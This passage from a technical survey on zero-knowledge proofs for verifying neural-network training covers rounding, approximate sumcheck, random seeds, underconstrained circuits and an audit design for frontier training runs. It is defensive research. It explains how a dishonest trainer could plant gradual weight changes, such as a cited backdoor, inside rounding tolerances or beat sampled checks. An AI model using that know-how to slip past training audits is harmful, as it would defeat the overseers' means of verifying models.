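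| Refereed delegation (Arun and colleagues) | 2.3–8.5 | Any false step; not yet available for split models | The referee and at least one provider | All providers see all weights and data |
| Per-layer proofs of every step | 50 (assumed) | Any departure from the declared rule, but not false data | No participant, though some systems need a trusted setup | Commitments, plus the activations and gradients that neighbours exchange |

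## Rounding, randomness and scale: theoretical and design studies

A per-layer proof can catch departures from the training rule that checks needing less computation miss. But the proofs timed so far cover an integer version of that rule, while large models train with rounded floating-point numbers. Training also involves random choices, and one training step of a large model produces far more numbers than any prover in those experiments had to handle. Researchers have proposed ways to address each of these obstacles, but most have not been implemented.

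### Why the order of addition matters

A rounded sum depends on the order of its additions. Large models usually train in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with only eight significant binary digits, so 257 rounds to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. GPUs often add in a 32-bit format instead, where the same thing happens with numbers above about 16.8 million.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that rounding breaks Freivalds' test, which compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. Suppose A is the single row (1, 1), and B has the rows (256, 1) and (0, 1). Their product C is (256, 2), with no rounding. With the test vector x = (1, 1), Cx is 258. But Bx is (257, 1), which rounds to (256, 1), and A(Bx) is then 257, which rounds to 256. The verifier would reject a correct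 product, and sumcheck has the same problem.

A verifier could accept small differences, but dishonest participants could exploit this tolerance. Suppose Ben accepts any new weight within 0.0001 of the correct one. If Ana is honest, her rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel, so after 5,000 steps they typically add up to about 0.0001 × √5,000, or 0.007. If she always uses the full tolerance in one direction, she can move her weight by 0.5, and all her proofs still pass. These figures ignore later gradients, which could shrink or amplify the difference. In a real stage, she could do this with millions of weights at once.

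Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor was a gradual change of this kind, but nobody has tested whether it could fit within a rounding tolerance. A limit on the total drift would be hard to enforce, because measuring the drift would require a more precise run for comparison.

### A sumcheck that tolerates errors

In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (EUROCRYPT 2026), Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues work out how much a dishonest prover gains when the verifier tolerates small errors. Their protocol works with any number format in which each addition, subtraction and multiplication is within a fixed distance ε of the exact result. The verifier's checks accept differences up to a tolerance δ, which halves in every round. The aim is to reject any claimed sum that is wrong by more than Δ.

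In an exact sumcheck, a false polynomial helps the prover only if it equals the true one at the random point. If the verifier tolerates small errors, the prover can also shrink its error over several rounds. Suppose the claimed sum is wrong by 8, and the verifier picks random numbers between 0 and 1. The prover adds 16(t − ½)² to the correct polynomial. This adds 4 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 1, so the two values sum to the false claim and the check passes. If the random t is between ¼ and ¾, which happens half the time, the remaining error is at most 1. The prover can do the same in the next round.

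Bitan and colleagues prove a limit on this progress. With v rounds, polynomials of degree d and random numbers from a set S, a false claim passes with probability at most

vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c).

The first term is the usual one for an exact sumcheck, and the second comes from shrinking errors. The constant c is about 3d for real numbers and about 2d if the verifier picks complex numbers on the unit circle, which gives the prover less room to cheat.

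The drawback is that the prover needs very high precision. In their example, a prover claims a value for the sum of the products of two vectors with 2³⁰ entries each. To catch a false claim half the time, Δ has to be 2¹¹¹ times as large as δ. To reduce the chance of missing it to below 2⁻³⁰, the ratio has to be 2²²⁷. An honest prover must get the sum right to within δ, so it has to compute 111 or 227 more binary digits than it can prove correct. BF16 has eight binary digits of precision, and even the 64-bit format has only 53.

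Bitan and colleagues note that two more 64-bit words per number would hold the 111 digits. But a participant could not use the sums its GPU produced during training. It would have to recompute them at high precision and prove separately that the GPU's results were close to the recomputed sums.

The non-interactive version is much weaker. If the prover gets its random numbers from a hash, it can try different messages in each round until one produces a number that shrinks the error. On the unit circle, the chance of success per attempt is at most about d/|S| + 2(δ/Δ)^(1/vd). For the example with 227 extra digits, this is 15%, so a forger could need only about seven attempts per round. Bitan and colleagues describe an attack that comes close to the bound. Reducing the chance to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ through precision alone would take about 6,000 extra digits. They conjecture that running parallel copies of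 the proof would also reduce it, but by their formula the same reduction would take over 1,000 copies.

A complete SNARK would also need commitments that tolerate approximation, which Bitan and colleagues leave to future work along with an implementation.

### From one sum to a whole circuit

A neural network chains many sums together, so errors from one layer enter the next. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to circuits with many layers of additions and multiplications. It adapts a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before, and repeats this step until it reaches the inputs.

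Both parties compute with limited precision, but the guarantee is relative to the exact output. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claim is within Δ₀ of that output, and with high probability rejects any claim more than Δ away. It may accept or reject claims in between. Das and colleagues set the tolerances by working backward from the input layer, so that an output error larger than Δ is very unlikely to shrink below the tolerance on the way.

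The extra precision grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit. For depth L, S gates and a soundness error of ε, on the order of L log S × log(L log S/ε) binary digits are enough, plus a smaller term for the size of the values. Eight matrix products like those in Sun and colleagues' network would have a depth of 88, because each needs one layer of multiplications and ten layers of additions. With 2³⁰ gates, a soundness error of one half and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives over 30,000 digits. This is a worst-case bound, so the true requirement may be much lower. But the example covers only a forward pass, and it leaves out ReLU, which is neither an addition nor a multiplication.

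Das and colleagues also describe an interactive zero-knowledge version. Its messages grow with the length of the witness, which in training includes all the private weights. Another version needs only one message in each direction and avoids the Fiat–Shamir method. However, checking the answer requires secrets that the verifier hides in its message, so a worker who joins later could not check it. Neither version is a non-interactive proof that anyone can verify.

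### Dropout, shuffling and seeds

Dropout and shuffling are easier to handle than rounding because the public seed proposed earlier for choosing batches can determine them too. Participants could compute the dropout pattern for layer 3 at step 40 by hashing the seed with the words "dropout, layer 3, step 40". Everyone can then compute the pattern, so the participant only has to prove that it applied the pattern. If the seed has to stay private, the participant commits to it before training and also proves that it computed the hash correctly.

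The seed has to cover every random choice. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer registers each source of randomness in advance and gives it its own label, so that no two sources produce the same numbers. Settings that change during training, such as the factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero, must follow a declared rule. The proofs don't cover anything the trainer leaves out. The seed is part of the trainer's private specification, so a dishonest trainer could try many seeds before committing to one, which a public seed would prevent.

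A seed can't reproduce events that depend on timing. In SWARM, for example, an activation goes to whichever worker is free. The participants would have to commit to a record of which worker processed each batch and prove their work against it.

Li, Cheng and colleagues consider dropout a serious obstacle. In their system, ProxyZKP, described in *A polynomial proxy model approach to verifiable decentralized federated learning* (2024), each participant trains a private network alongside a simpler proxy model, and the loss of each includes the difference between their outputs. Participants exchange and prove only the proxy's gradients, which avoids proving the private network.

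The proxy replaces ReLU with a quadratic polynomial, so its output is a polynomial in the inputs. This suits Li and colleagues' proof method, which reduces a polynomial in many variables to checks on polynomials in one variable. They report proof times 30 to 50% shorter than with zk-SNARKs or Bulletproofs, another proof system. But the models are tiny, with 7,960 and 2,590 weights, and the polynomials grow quickly. The larger model, with 784 inputs and ten hidden neurons, already has 307,720 quadratic terms.

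The private network can use dropout because no proof covers it. But its outputs enter the proxy's gradient, so a participant who made up those outputs could steer the proxy while still following the declared formula. Li and colleagues also add privacy noise to the gradients after proving them, so a participant could disguise other changes as noise.

ProxyZKP is designed for participants who each train a complete model. In a split model, each stage needs the activations of the actual previous stage, so a proof about a substitute for that stage would not help. A committed seed solves the original problem more directly.

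### Missing and redundant checks in circuits

Even with exact numbers and a fixed seed, the circuit has to contain the right checks. The ReLU circuit in the section on proof techniques would accept −3 as an output if it did not check that every bit is 0 or 1. The proof system would still work correctly, but it would prove too weak a statement. Circuits that lack necessary checks are called underconstrained, and attackers have exploited them to forge transactions in real systems.

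Software that converts networks into circuits adds many checks to be safe, and some are unnecessary. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026), by Xue, Zhou and colleagues, studies two such programs, ezkl and zkml, which both give each operation all the checks it would need on its own. If one operation checks that a number is between 0 and 200, and the next checks that the same number is between 0 and 100, the first check is redundant.

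Removing redundant checks can be dangerous because each of two checks may be redundant only while the other remains. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that x and y are both between 0 and 10. Either range check can be removed, because the sum and the other range check imply it. If both are removed, a prover could use x = 25 and y = −15.

Xue and colleagues call the removal of constraints sound if the remaining constraints still imply all the removed ones, so that no new witness passes. Their tool records which constraints establish each fact about a number. It removes a check only if it can derive the same facts from the remaining constraints without circular reasoning. On circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints, it removed 25.5% on average and 48.7% at most. Earlier tools, which look only at the form of the constraints, removed at most 0.4%.

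Proving time fell by 33.4% on average and by 72.8% in the best case, a 3.7-fold speedup. That speedup is useful but small compared with the overhead of 10,000 times or more that Xue and colleagues cite for proofs of inference. They tested only inference circuits. Training circuits might contain even more redundancy, because the backward pass reuses many numbers from the forward pass.

If the original circuit lacks a necessary check, the shorter circuit the tool produces lacks it too, so someone still has to compare the circuit with the declared training rule.

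In a split model, it would also be better to run the tool separately on each participant's circuit. Suppose the tool removed a range check from Ana's circuit because Ben's circuit checks the same activation. If Ana then sent a number outside the range, her proof would pass and Ben would be unable to produce his. The bad value would still be stopped, but Ben would appear to be at fault instead of Ana.

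### A design for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an auditor could verify the training of the largest models within about three years. Their design is meant for regulators, who currently rely on developers to report their own training compute. The EU AI Act, for example, sets a threshold for general-purpose models at about 10²⁵ operations. The design assumes that one trainer controls the whole model, but the rounding problem it addresses also arises in split models.

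1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training step. The specification stays private. It lists every operation, the number formats, the order of additions and the seeds.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
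3. During training, the GPUs hash six tables of numbers in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. The trainer publishes the root of each Merkle tree.
4. Recording devices on the network hash the data that passes between machines. Without them, the trainer could publish consistent commitments for a run that never took place.
5. After these hashes are final, the auditor picks steps and entries at random. The trainer repeats the chosen computation and proves that the entries are correct.

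The trainer makes the proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly on a simulated processor. Simulating every floating-point operation would be very slow, so the design adds eight special circuits for common operations. To check a BF16 multiplication, the circuit splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits. These are whole numbers, so it can check the product and the rounding exactly. It follows the declared order of additions and needs no tolerance.

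But it also can't use the random tests that make matrix products quick to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, and a proving speed of a million constraints per second per GPU. For a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, proving all the matrix products with weights for 2,048 tokens would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, or seven years on 1,024 GPUs. (The paper gives 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, about 25 times what its dimensions imply.) The same GPUs could do the training computation for those tokens in about a twentieth of a second, at the speed assumed in the earlier cost model.

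The design therefore has the trainer prove only a random sample of 4,605 entries from each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the chance that none of them is sampled is at most 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry is false in a table of 2,048 × 16,384, the chance of sampling it is 0.014%. A participant who altered a few weights would almost certainly escape detection, even at a step that the auditor examined.

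With sampling, a proof of one full step on 2,048 tokens would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so by the same formulas a batch of a million tokens would take about 15 times as long. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest ten full-step proofs and more than 10,000 smaller ones, which would cost $326,000 in total. With million-token batches, the ten full proofs alone would cost about $2 million, still only 2% of the $100 million training budget they assume.

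Much of the design rests on estimates and assumptions.

| Part of the design | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time to make results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Extra training time for hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated from an early version that added 1.6–3.3% |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | 90 (range 50–150) | Estimated |
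| Proving speed per GPU | A million constraints per second | Assumed from general benchmarks; possibly optimistic |
| Time to prove a full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from the two rows above |
| Storage for the weights of the last 100 steps | 81 TB | Calculated |
| Secure network recorders | None suitable yet | Assumed |
| Time until a working proof of concept | 36 months | Estimated; depends on open problems |

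The measured overhead rises with the length of the text, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. These figures exclude setups that divide each layer among several GPUs in one machine. In those setups, fixing the order of addition cut the speed of data exchange by 64 to 89%, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a custom program to recover most of the lost speed.

They list thirteen open problems:

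- **Proofs:** find a quick test for floating-point matrix products, reduce the number of constraints per operation, and prove backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights.
- **Repeatable results:** make the backward pass of attention repeatable with less than 5% overhead, and describe the exact rounding of each type of chip.
- **Hardware:** build an open network recorder that can keep up with the traffic, match the recorded bytes to the trainer's tables, observe traffic inside each machine, and distinguish hardware faults from cheating.
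- **Other kinds of training:** cover models that send each token to only some of their layers' parts, reinforcement learning, and training across several data centres.
- **Software:** convert ordinary training code into the private specification.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the proof of backpropagation the riskiest item. Nobody has produced one for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, and they would have to redesign the protocol if they hit a fundamental obstacle.

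In any system of exact proofs, a hardware fault could make an honest participant fail verification, and a dishonest participant could blame a fault for a deliberate change. According to the paper, GPUs silently produce a wrong result about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, so a run of ten million GPU-hours would contain about 100 to 1,000 such errors. In a split model, participants could repeat any step whose proof fails, whatever the cause.

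When a model is split between participants, there may be less need for a device that records network traffic. The recipient of an activation can confirm what it received, which partly replaces the device unless the sender and recipient collude.

### Committing to every activation

Proving each layer's computation at every step would require commitments to all activations and gradients, not only the six tables in each layer. The dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B allow a rough estimate for one step on 2²⁰ (about a million) tokens.

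Across the model's 126 layers, the six tables take up 35 GB for 2,048 tokens and 18 TB for the larger batch. Each layer also computes three wider tables, with 53,248 numbers per token, which bring the total for the larger batch to 60 TB. The corresponding gradients double this to 120 TB, as much as the memory of 1,500 GPUs with 80 GB each. Participants could save only the layer outputs, which take up 4.3 TB, and recompute the rest when they make the proofs.

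The commitments add little traffic between participants. A Merkle root takes 32 bytes, so the roots for all the tables would total about 73 kB per step. Hyrax commitments would take about 11 GB for the whole model if each entry takes 32 bytes. By comparison, each stage already sends 34 GB of activations to the next one and receives as much back in gradients.

Commitments take much more work to compute if they have to support sumcheck proofs. The table assumes 1,024 GPUs and uses the hashing speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give, the commitment speed that Liang and colleagues measured for weights, and the training speed from the earlier cost model.

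| Work for one step | Time |
|---|---|
| Training computation | 25 seconds |
| Hashing all activations and gradients | 1–1.5 seconds |
| Committing to them for sumcheck proofs | 2–2.3 hours |

Hashing would add 4 to 6% to the step time if it could not run in the background. The sumcheck commitments would take about 300 times as long as the step, not including the time to prove the layers.
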